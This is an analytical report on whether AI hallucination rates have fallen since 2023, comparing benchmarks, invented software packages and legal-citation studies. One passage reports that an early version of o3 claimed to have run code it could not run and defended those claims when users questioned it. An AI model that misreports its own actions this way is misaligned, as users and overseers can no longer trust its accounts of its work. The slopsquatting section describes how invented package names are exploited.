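As models improve, test designers remove questions that have become too easy, which makes the same model look worse. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions. Removing 30 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy from 60% to 43% and raises its error share from 20% to 29%. Its conditional rate stays at 50%, because that rate counts only the questions it didn't get right. This is an advantage of the conditional rate when a test changes over time.

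Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in this way in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had previously published, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. It also switched to a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to mark the answers. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and that most models score lower on the new one because the questions changed.

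GPT-6 Astra's conditional rate barely changed, from 51% on the old version to 50% on the new one, as expected if the main change was removing easy questions. Argon's drop in error share is harder to explain. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in September, reported an accuracy of 50% and a conditional rate of 15%, which gives an error share of 7.5%. A month later, on version 1.1, its error share was about 2%.

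One possible reason is that many of Argon's original errors came from faulty questions. A model that knows the right answer will state it confidently, and the marker will reject it if the reference answer is wrong. Such cases could make up most of the errors of a model that is wrong 7.5% of the time, but a much smaller share of the errors of Astra, which is wrong 19% of the time. The new marker could also be responsible, or Google may have changed the model, which it was still releasing to selected users. A chart combining the two figures would show hallucinations falling by almost three-quarters in a month for a model with the same name.

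Published answers can also leak into training data, and a model that has memorised them will score higher than it would on unseen questions. Designers guard against this by keeping questions private. Artificial Analysis (2026) says that 60% of its Intelligence Index now relies on private test sets or answers. When it launched AA-Omniscience v1.1, it also compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions, and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. The public questions were new then, so this doesn't prove that leaks are rare, but it does provide a baseline. If later models score much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, leaked answers will be the likely reason.

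### A like-for-like comparison

To find out whether a newer model hallucinates less than an older one, a tester should give both the same questions, instructions and access to search, and have the same grader mark their answers. Neither model should have been used to select the questions. The tester should then publish the shares of right, wrong and missing answers so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

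The difference also has to be larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. When Jackson and colleagues repeated AA-Omniscience, a model's net score changed very little, with a standard deviation of at most half a point. But a different sample of 3,000 equally hard questions could easily move an error share of 12% by a point in either direction.

Artificial Analysis meets most of these conditions when it runs older models on a new version of its test. But developers eventually withdraw their models, and then nobody can test them again. For models from 2023 and 2024, the best available evidence is often an old score on a test whose questions haven't changed, such as SimpleQA, as long as the instructions, search settings and marking have also stayed the same.

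## Have error rates on general questions fallen since 2023?

Error rates have fallen since 2023 on most tests run on successive models. The drop ranges from about four-fifths on summaries of short documents to almost nothing on the names of software packages. In 2025, some of OpenAI's new models made more errors than the ones they replaced.

### Summaries of supplied documents

Vectara's leaderboard, one of the longest series of error rates, tracks how often models' summaries contain something the source document doesn't support. When the company first published the test in November 2023, rates ranged from 3% for OpenAI's GPT-4 to 27% for one of Google's models. By 2025 the best models had reached 1–2%, and The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* puts the lowest rate late that year at about 0.6%.

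The lowest error rate among the models tested fell from 3% to 0.6%, a drop of four-fifths. Measuring from 27%, the rate of the worst early model, would exaggerate the improvement because 0.6% is the rate of the best later model. In 2024, Vectara also replaced the model that checks the summaries, so part of the drop may come from the change of checker.

By 2025 the test had become too easy to separate the leading models. It used only about a thousand short documents, so a rate of 0.6% meant about six faulty summaries. A few mistakes by the checker could change the ranking.

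In November 2025 Vectara moved to a harder set of more than 7,700 articles, some of them 32,000 tokens long, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. GPT-5's rate rose from 1.4% on the old documents to more than 10% on the new ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also exceeded 10%. The 3.3% that Voss quotes for Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from this version and was among the lowest rates on it. A chart that joined the two versions would show a sharp rise in hallucinations in late 2025, even though only the documents had changed.

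The fall in error rates on short documents looks like real progress. But at the end of 2025, several of the most capable models still added unsupported information to at least one in ten summaries on the harder test.

Many of the models with high rates were reasoning models. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained model as V3, so the two can be compared closely. On Vectara's older documents, R1's rate was 14.3% and V3's was 3.9%.

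### Why did some error rates rise in 2025?

OpenAI reported a similar rise in April 2025, when it compared two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with the older o1 on PersonQA, its private test of facts about people. The results appeared in the models' system card, a report on safety testing published with their release.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
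| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the right and wrong answers, so it should consist mostly of abstentions.

The increase is too large to be noise. OpenAI's earlier figure for o1, from December 2024, was 20%, which suggests that results can move by a few points between reports, but o3's error rate was double o1's. Reasoning models had not always done worse on this test. In the December results, o1 was wrong less often than GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, which got 30% of the questions wrong.

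OpenAI said this was because o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims and more false ones. The figures fit this explanation. Out of every 100 questions, o1 answered 63 and o3 answered 92, with o3 giving 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. For o4-mini, OpenAI said that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It also said that the results needed more research.

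This describes what changed but doesn't explain why o3 had become so likely to answer. The research lab Transluce found a related problem in an early version of o3. According to Candid.Technology, the model often claimed to have taken actions it could not take, such as running Python code, and justified these claims when users questioned them.

Transluce suggested that the reinforcement learning used to train OpenAI's reasoning models might amplify problems that other training normally reduces. It also noted that o3 had no access to its reasoning from earlier in a conversation, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model may have given a made-up explanation.

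The explanations from OpenAI and Transluce are compatible. A reward for correct answers would make a model attempt more questions, which is what OpenAI observed. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, this kind of reward made small models stop refusing unanswerable questions, which supports the same explanation. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which rewards it used for o3, and the company has not published an experiment that isolates the cause.

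The rise did not last on every test. On SimpleQA, the error rate fell from 75% for o4-mini to 26% for GPT-5-mini in OpenAI's 2025 comparison. OpenAI's tests on real conversations also show a large improvement after o3. According to The Day After AI, OpenAI published no PersonQA score for GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, so it is unclear whether the rise continued on that test.

### OpenAI's tests on real conversations

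*Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, part of the results OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, measured errors in models' answers to the kinds of requests most people send ChatGPT, rather than to quiz questions. The models could search the web.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
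| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

OpenAI presented the main version of GPT-5 as the successor to GPT-4o, and the thinking version, a reasoning model, as the successor to o3. Major errors were 44% less common in the main version than in GPT-4o, and 78% less common in the thinking version than in o3.

The thinking version gave nearly as many correct claims per reply as o3, so its improvement did not come from much shorter or vaguer answers. The main version gave about one fewer correct claim per reply than GPT-4o, which may explain a little of its improvement.

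Four months later OpenAI released GPT-5.2 with new results. Aigazine reports that the share of claims that were wrong rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of replies with a major error also rose, from 7.3% for GPT-5 to 8.8% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2.

These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. For GPT-5's thinking version, the share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% in August to 1.1% in December, while the share of replies with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the model could hardly have moved the two measures so far in opposite directions, so the prompts, the marking or the way of counting claims must have changed. The 94% fall from o3's 12.7% in the first test to GPT-5.2's 0.8% in the second is therefore not a reliable measure of improvement.

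Because GPT-5 appears in both tests, a fairer way to join them is to multiply the change from o3 to GPT-5 by the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. GPT-5's level of major errors was 22% of o3's, and GPT-5.2's was 79% of GPT-5's. Multiplying these gives about 17%, a fall of 83% from o3 to GPT-5.2. The same calculation for individual claims gives a fall of 74%. Both results assume that each proportional change would have been about the same on the other test, which is at best roughly true.

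The next comparison does not continue this series. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model that OpenAI was replacing in ChatGPT, rather than with a thinking model from the earlier series. A language model with web access checked the replies for factual errors. Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on medical, legal and financial prompts and about 30% fewer on the other two sets.

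One of the three sets consists of conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by earlier models, which favours any new model. OpenAI drew another set from fact-heavy conversations without selecting for flagged mistakes, and Sol's improvement there was about the same size, so the selection can't explain most of the improvement. OpenAI also warns that the prompts are unusually difficult and that the error rates on them don't describe ordinary use.

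### Figures that changed after publication

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that afternoon, the page listed the rates as 2% and 9.4%, but by the next day it had returned to the original figures. Forlini (2026) found these changes by comparing archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

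The gap between the models barely changed, from 8.0 points to 7.4 and back to 8.0, but Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's in the first pair of figures to almost five times in the second. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most such tests vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and run. A few points matter little when half the answers are wrong, but Astra's entire rate is only a few points.

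Outsiders have little chance of telling which figure is better. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details of the internal test and omitted the number of questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on user-flagged conversations that measures whether the model makes any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at low effort settings. Error rates therefore seem to have fallen from Sol to Astra, though the size of the drop is uncertain.

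It is less clear whether the improvement continued after that. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and 极客公园, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that some developers complained it hallucinated more. Such complaints come from people trying different tasks, so they can't be used to extend any of the series, but they are a reason not to assume that each release makes fewer errors than the last.

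Error rates are harder to track over time in other developers' reports. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, states that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. Anthropic tested it for false statements about the world and for what the company calls input hallucinations. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 gave the model's accuracy on SimpleQA but not its error rate. Comparing the three companies' models over time requires a test that somebody else runs on all of them.

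### Hard questions without web search

AA-Omniscience has been running since November 2025. At its launch, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score, which Jackson and colleagues report as 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100.

By April 2026 the leading score had reached 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis. In a later Artificial Analysis snapshot, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. All these scores come from the original version of the test.

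A net score can rise because a model gets more questions right or because it gets fewer wrong. The table separates the two for successive models from three companies. Artificial Analysis usually published only some of the figures for each model, but the others follow from the formulas. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, the net score was 33 and the conditional hallucination rate was 50%. If *c* is the percentage of questions it got right, then

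*c* − 0.5 × (100 − *c*) = 33

so *c* is about 55 and the model was wrong on about 22% of the questions.

| Model | Reported | Correct | Wrong | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 59% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
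| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 41% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 7.5% | 15% |

The conditional rates for April come from The Decoder, and those for the two newest OpenAI models come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

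All three companies' newer models got fewer questions wrong than the models the companies had at the end of 2025. The share of questions they got wrong fell by about three-fifths at OpenAI in ten months, by about four-fifths at Google, and by about a third at Anthropic between November and April.

Over three OpenAI models, the error share fell from 49% to 37% and then stayed about the same, while the conditional rate rose from 81% to 92%. The models gave fewer wrong answers overall because they knew more, but when they didn't know an answer they were even more likely to guess. The two measures fell together only with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis described it as hallucinating half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is true of the error share and close to true of the conditional rate.

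The models did not all run at the same effort setting; for example, GPT-5 ran at high effort and GPT-6 Astra at maximum. Some of the later models' advantage may also come from the test using questions selected because they were hard for 2025 models. But this is unlikely to explain the twofold difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, since neither existed when the test began.

Artificial Analysis switched to a harder version of the test in October 2026, so later scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly in December and only about 12% incorrectly. No model had answered more than 67% correctly on the original version.

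Most of the drop in error share from earlier Claude models to Fable 5.2 seems real. Removing easy questions should have raised the error share, and correcting faulty ones probably explains little of the drop, since GPT-6 Astra's conditional rate barely changed between the versions. However, comparing figures from before and after the change can't give an exact rate of decline.

Fable 5.2 gave far fewer false answers than Opus 4.1 had a year earlier, but its conditional rate was higher, at about 57%.

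### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers often install packages of existing code from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker then registers malicious code under that name, anyone who follows the suggestion will download it. Security researchers call this attack "slopsquatting".

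Spracklen and colleagues measured how often this happened with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the package names mentioned by commercial models were invented, and 21.7% of those mentioned by open models. The best result was 3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same 39,969 prompts to five newer models in April 2026, with these results:

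| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Replies with an invented package | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

The best of the five matched the best model of 2024. The four commercial models averaged about 4.4%, slightly below the 5.2% of two years earlier. Only the open models had clearly improved, but the five included just one open model, DeepSeek V3.2.

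GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention (first column) but the lowest rate per reply (second column) because it declined almost a third of the prompts or returned no usable code for them. A reply without code can't contain an invented package, so it lowers the rate per reply but doesn't affect the rate per mention. The 2024 figures are also rates per mention, so only the first column is comparable with them.

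Even the small fall in the commercial average may not be real. In the first three versions of the paper, Churilov compared names with a fixed list of packages from 2025 and found rates of 4.6–6.1%. For the latest version, he checked every name against the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also stopped counting a name as invented if it was used correctly in an import statement. In Python, the name used to load a package can differ from the name used to install it, so correct code can appear to reference a nonexistent package.

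These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. They are sensible, but Churilov didn't apply them to the 2024 results. If those results contain similar false alarms, the uncorrected 2026 rates are the fairer comparison. They average about 5.5% for the four commercial models, slightly worse than in 2024.

The newer models may have trained on the prompts, which have been public since January 2025. Churilov expects that this would lower their rates, so it is another reason to doubt that there was any progress.

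However, the five models were not the strongest of their time. Churilov collected his answers in April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all appeared on Artificial Analysis's test, but he tested smaller or older models from the same companies. He also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 study, was OpenAI's leading model for part of that period. The study shows that ordinary coding models in 2026 invented packages about as often as a leading model had two years before, but it doesn't show whether the leading models have improved.

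The pattern of errors changed more than their overall number. In 2024, the error rate was higher for JavaScript than for Python, but in 2026 it was higher for Python in every model, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Within the Claude family, the smaller Haiku made fewer errors than the larger Sonnet, whereas larger models usually made fewer errors in the earlier study.

All five models invented the same 104 names. Churilov suggests that online tutorials may refer to packages by informal names, which models from different companies then learn. More than half of these names differ from a real package's name by a single letter or symbol.

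Churilov followed 2,282 invented package names, and people registered 25 of them, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

### Invented references and answers about the news

Studies of invented references have mostly used different topics and prompts, so it is hard to get a trend from them. The clearest improvement appears within a single study. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked two versions of ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics. Works that didn't exist made up 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4.

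Two years later, Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health, and 19.9% of its 176 references were invented. Nearly half of the real ones contained an error such as a wrong date or page number. The difference between 18% and 19.9% doesn't show that models got worse, because the subjects were different and some were deliberately obscure. But the result gives no sign that the fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had continued. It is also little evidence about chatbots that look up each reference before they cite it.

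In a study published in February 2025, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about current events, and its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. The BBC repeated the work later that year as part of a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study, in which 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers.

In the BBC's part of the EBU study, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Across all the broadcasters, it was 45%. These are not hallucination rates, because the journalists also counted missing context, opinions presented as facts, and claims that the cited source didn't support. In the full study, 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and out-of-date information.

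NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found a change in the opposite direction. It regularly gives ten leading chatbots prompts based on false claims circulating online. Some of the prompts are neutral questions, some assume the claim is true, and some imitate a person trying to spread it.

| NewsGuard's result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
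| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |

The chatbots repeated false claims about twice as often as a year earlier, but they also corrected them more often. Both rates could rise because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Similarly, o3 gave both more right answers and more wrong ones than o1 on PersonQA.

NewsGuard has to update the false claims in its test to keep up with current events, so the questions were not identical in the two years. A difference in difficulty would hardly explain why the number of unanswered prompts fell to zero. NewsGuard also chooses claims that someone is actively spreading, and a third of its prompts are written as if by a bad actor. Its 35% therefore measures how chatbots respond to misinformation, not how often they are wrong about the news in general.

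The BBC and NewsGuard results are from 2025, before the models with the lowest rates on AA-Omniscience came out, so these results can't show whether answers about the news improved in 2026.

### Did hallucinations fall from 38% to 8.2%?

A popular claim is that overall hallucination rates fell from 38% to 8.2%. The table below lists the main comparisons, with the earlier figure first.

| Test and measure | Earlier | Later |
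|---|---|---|
| Vectara's short documents, best model | 3% (2023) | 0.6% (2025) |
| Invented references, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 55% (2023) | 18% (2023) |
| PersonQA, wrong answers, o1 and o3 | 16% (2025) | 33% (2025) |
| Real ChatGPT requests, major errors, o3 and GPT-5 thinking | 22.0% (2025) | 4.8% (2025) |
| AA-Omniscience, wrong answers, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra | 49% (2025) | 19% (2026) |
| Invented packages, best model | 3.59% (2024) | 3.63% (2026) |
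| BBC, answers with a significant problem | 51% (2025) | 37% (2025) |
| NewsGuard, false claims repeated | 18% (2024) | 35% (2025) |

None of these series starts near 38% and ends near 8.2%. There is also no obvious way to combine them into one that does, because they count different things: summaries, claims, package names and replies to leading questions.

GPT-5's rate ranged from 1.4% on Vectara's short documents to 49% on AA-Omniscience. Comparing an early figure from hard questions with a recent one from summaries could therefore show a large fall even if no model had improved.

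A fall from 38% to 8.2% is a reduction of 78%, and some models did improve by about that much on particular tasks. Major errors on real ChatGPT requests fell by 78% between o3 and GPT-5's thinking version, and unsupported statements in summaries of short documents fell by about 80% in two years. But the claim that a single error rate for all questions fell from 38% to 8.2% lacks support. Establishing it would require asking models from both dates the same broad set of questions and marking all the answers in the same way.

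## How often are models wrong about the law, and has that improved?

ChatGPT invents fewer court cases than it did in 2023, but more than it did in mid-2024. When given the same set of legal drafting requests, about 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were false, compared with 1.23% from GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Most other tests of legal accuracy used different questions and different kinds of system, so their results can't be combined to show a trend.

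### Why law is a hard case

American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and each citation has to be exact. "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, where *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* appears. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) describe a ChatGPT model giving that citation for a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*.

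A few famous decisions come up constantly in legal writing, but most hardly ever do. Pretrained models tend to get rare, arbitrary facts wrong, such as the birthdays of obscure people and the citations of obscure cases.

The right answer to a legal question also depends on where and when someone asks it. Appeals courts in different parts of the United States sometimes disagree about the same law, and a new decision can overturn a rule that decades of documents describe as settled. In an example from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), the legal research tool Lexis+ AI stated that the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still applied to abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The tool linked to a real decision that was still in force, but relied on that decision's description of *Casey*.

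As this example shows, looking things up doesn't always help. Most search systems choose passages whose wording resembles the question, but that wording may not show whether a passage applies in the user's state or is still good law. Some legal questions have no agreed answer for a search to find.

### Questions about real court cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) reported the first systematic test of legal hallucinations. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts: the district courts (where most cases start), the appeals courts and the Supreme Court. They then asked four models 14 kinds of question, from whether a case existed to what legal rule it established. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 all had to answer from memory.

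Dahl and colleagues could check the answers to nine kinds of question against legal databases. GPT-4 was wrong on 58% of these questions and Llama 2 on 88%, with the other two models in between. The few questions that a model declined to answer are included in the totals but not counted as wrong.

The table shows how often GPT-4 was wrong on four kinds of question after seeing three worked examples.

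| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Which earlier case does it cite? | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |

When Dahl and colleagues combined all the questions they could check, the models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. The first row exaggerates this pattern because the question included the case's citation. Each level of court has its own series of volumes, so a model that recognised the series had only one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals court case and 94 for a district court case. The last row shows the opposite pattern, possibly because GPT-4 declined more often when asked for the citation of an obscure case.

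Among Supreme Court cases, error rates also depended on how well known the case was. Dahl and colleagues ranked the Court's decisions by how central they were in the network of citations between cases. Every model except Llama 2 erred much less often on decisions above the 90th percentile. The models also did better on decisions from the 1950s and 1960s than on the oldest and newest ones.

This is roughly what you would expect if models mainly get rare facts wrong. But the models did worst on the appeals court for Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally consider the most influential, so a court's fame doesn't fully explain the results.

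The 58% figure depends heavily on the mix of questions. When asked whether a court had affirmed or reversed the decision under appeal, GPT-4 was wrong 45% of the time for the Supreme Court and 50% for the appeals courts, about as often as if it had guessed at random. A test with more of these questions and fewer about who wrote an opinion would have produced a lower overall rate for the same model.

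For one kind of question, the error rate depended heavily on whether the prompt included examples. When Dahl and colleagues asked for a quotation from an appeals court case, GPT-3.5 almost never produced a false one without examples, but it did so every time after three worked examples. GPT-4's rate rose from 0.1% to 64%. Abstentions didn't count as hallucinations, so the models had probably been declining to quote until the examples made it clear that a quotation was expected.

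Dahl and colleagues had no database for checking answers to the five hardest kinds of question, such as what rule a case established, so they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions between the two answers. GPT-4's own answers about the rule contradicted each other for 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals court cases.

A contradiction proves only that at least one of the two answers is false, so the minimum share of false answers is half of these figures, or 30% and about 42%, although Dahl and colleagues treat the full figures as minimum hallucination rates. The true rates were probably well above those halved figures, because a model that makes the same mistake twice doesn't contradict itself. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the experiment's answers about legal rules by hand and could confirm only 42 as free of hallucination. If those answers were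 typical, about 86% were false.

### Questions that contain a mistake

People who research an unfamiliar area of law often start with a false assumption. To simulate this, Dahl and colleagues asked the models about dissenting opinions that judges had never written. They also asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled certain decisions, when it had overruled none of them.

| Model | Described a Supreme Court dissent that didn't exist | Gave a year for an overruling that didn't happen |
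|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 82% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 3% |

Llama 2's excellent results are misleading because it often rejected the question by stating that the case or the judge didn't exist, when both were real and only the dissent was invented. The same tendency to deny things led it, after seeing worked examples, to deny the existence of nearly every real case in the main test.

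The models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers to trust. Dahl and colleagues measured it by asking the same question ten more times and counting how many answers agreed with the original. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its calibration error was 19 percentage points, compared with 6 for PaLM 2.

Dahl and colleagues conclude that the risks are highest for people without a lawyer. These people are more likely to ask a question based on a misunderstanding, and their cases usually start in the lower courts, about which the models were least accurate.

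### Research tools that retrieve documents

Legal publishers presented retrieval as the solution to these errors. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from Lexis+ AI, and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

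The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 were about differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, and 30 were about simple facts of cases. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

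Magesh and colleagues used a wider definition of hallucination than Dahl and colleagues did. In the journal version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), a response is a hallucination if it makes a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support its claims. A response that says the US constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct, but it is still a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. A refusal or a correct response with no citation counts as incomplete.

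| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | about half |

The last column is calculated from the other three. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but only because it rarely gave a complete answer. It searched guides written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, not court decisions and statutes, so it often had nothing relevant to retrieve.

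Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which helps explain its high error rate. Some of its mistakes were basic. One answer stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Other answers gave the opposite of what a court had decided or presented one side's argument as the court's view. The cited cases were real, so a lawyer would have had to read them to notice the problem.

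All the responses were marked by hand, which involved some judgement. When another person marked a sample of 48 without seeing the original labels, the two sets of labels matched 85% of the time.

Magesh and colleagues also put the same questions to GPT-4, which had no documents to search, and it hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. However, they had instructed GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have made it guess more. The tools' advantage over GPT-4 also came partly from answering less often. Direct answers from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

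### Did the tools break their makers' promises?

Whether a legal research tool is "hallucination-free" depends on what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis promised hallucination-free *linked citations*, and its links did lead to real legal documents. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another used it for any plausible but completely false response.

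Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet the narrow definition by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case. They also asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed. The tool named a real case that a different judge had decided, so its answer was false even though the citation was genuine.

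The wider definition fits what a lawyer needs from a research tool. The narrow promise was still useful, since courts most often punish lawyers for citing invented cases. The 17–33% range is not the rate at which these tools made up cases, which was presumably much lower.

Magesh and colleagues designed the questions to reveal errors that retrieval doesn't prevent, so the questions may have been unusually hard. But hallucinations were also common on general research questions, and the tools were most accurate on trick questions with false premises.

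Commentators still quote these results as current. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) states that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate at rates of 17–33%. But the figures describe three products as they worked in spring 2024, and may be too high or too low for the versions lawyers use now.

### Can later results be compared with these?

The drop from 58–88% to 17–33% is not good evidence of progress, because the two studies tested different things. (Magesh and colleagues quote the earlier range as 58–82%.) Dahl and colleagues tested general models, without search, on randomly chosen cases, most of them obscure. Magesh and colleagues tested specialised tools with search on research questions, and they counted misleading citations, which the first study did not. The tests also took place within months of each other, too short a time to show much of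 a trend.

*VLAIR* (2025), a more recent test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared three legal research products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. An answer counted as accurate only if it was substantively correct and contained nothing incorrect.

LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI products finished within four points of each other overall, so the specialised products had little or no lead over ChatGPT. Alexi, one of the specialised products, announced through Business Wire that it had scored 80% for accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers.

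Human research also contains mistakes, and 29% of the lawyers' answers fell short by the same standard. Neither that figure nor Alexi's 20% is a hallucination rate, because an answer could also fall short by leaving the question unanswered.

The Vals study did not retest the tools from 2024. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but then didn't want its results published. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to make legal AI look better than it is.

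Newer tests use longer tasks. The legal AI company Harvey released one in May 2026, which Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) describe in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*. In each task, the model receives an instruction and a client's files and has to produce a document that a lawyer could review. A list of criteria determines whether the work is good enough.

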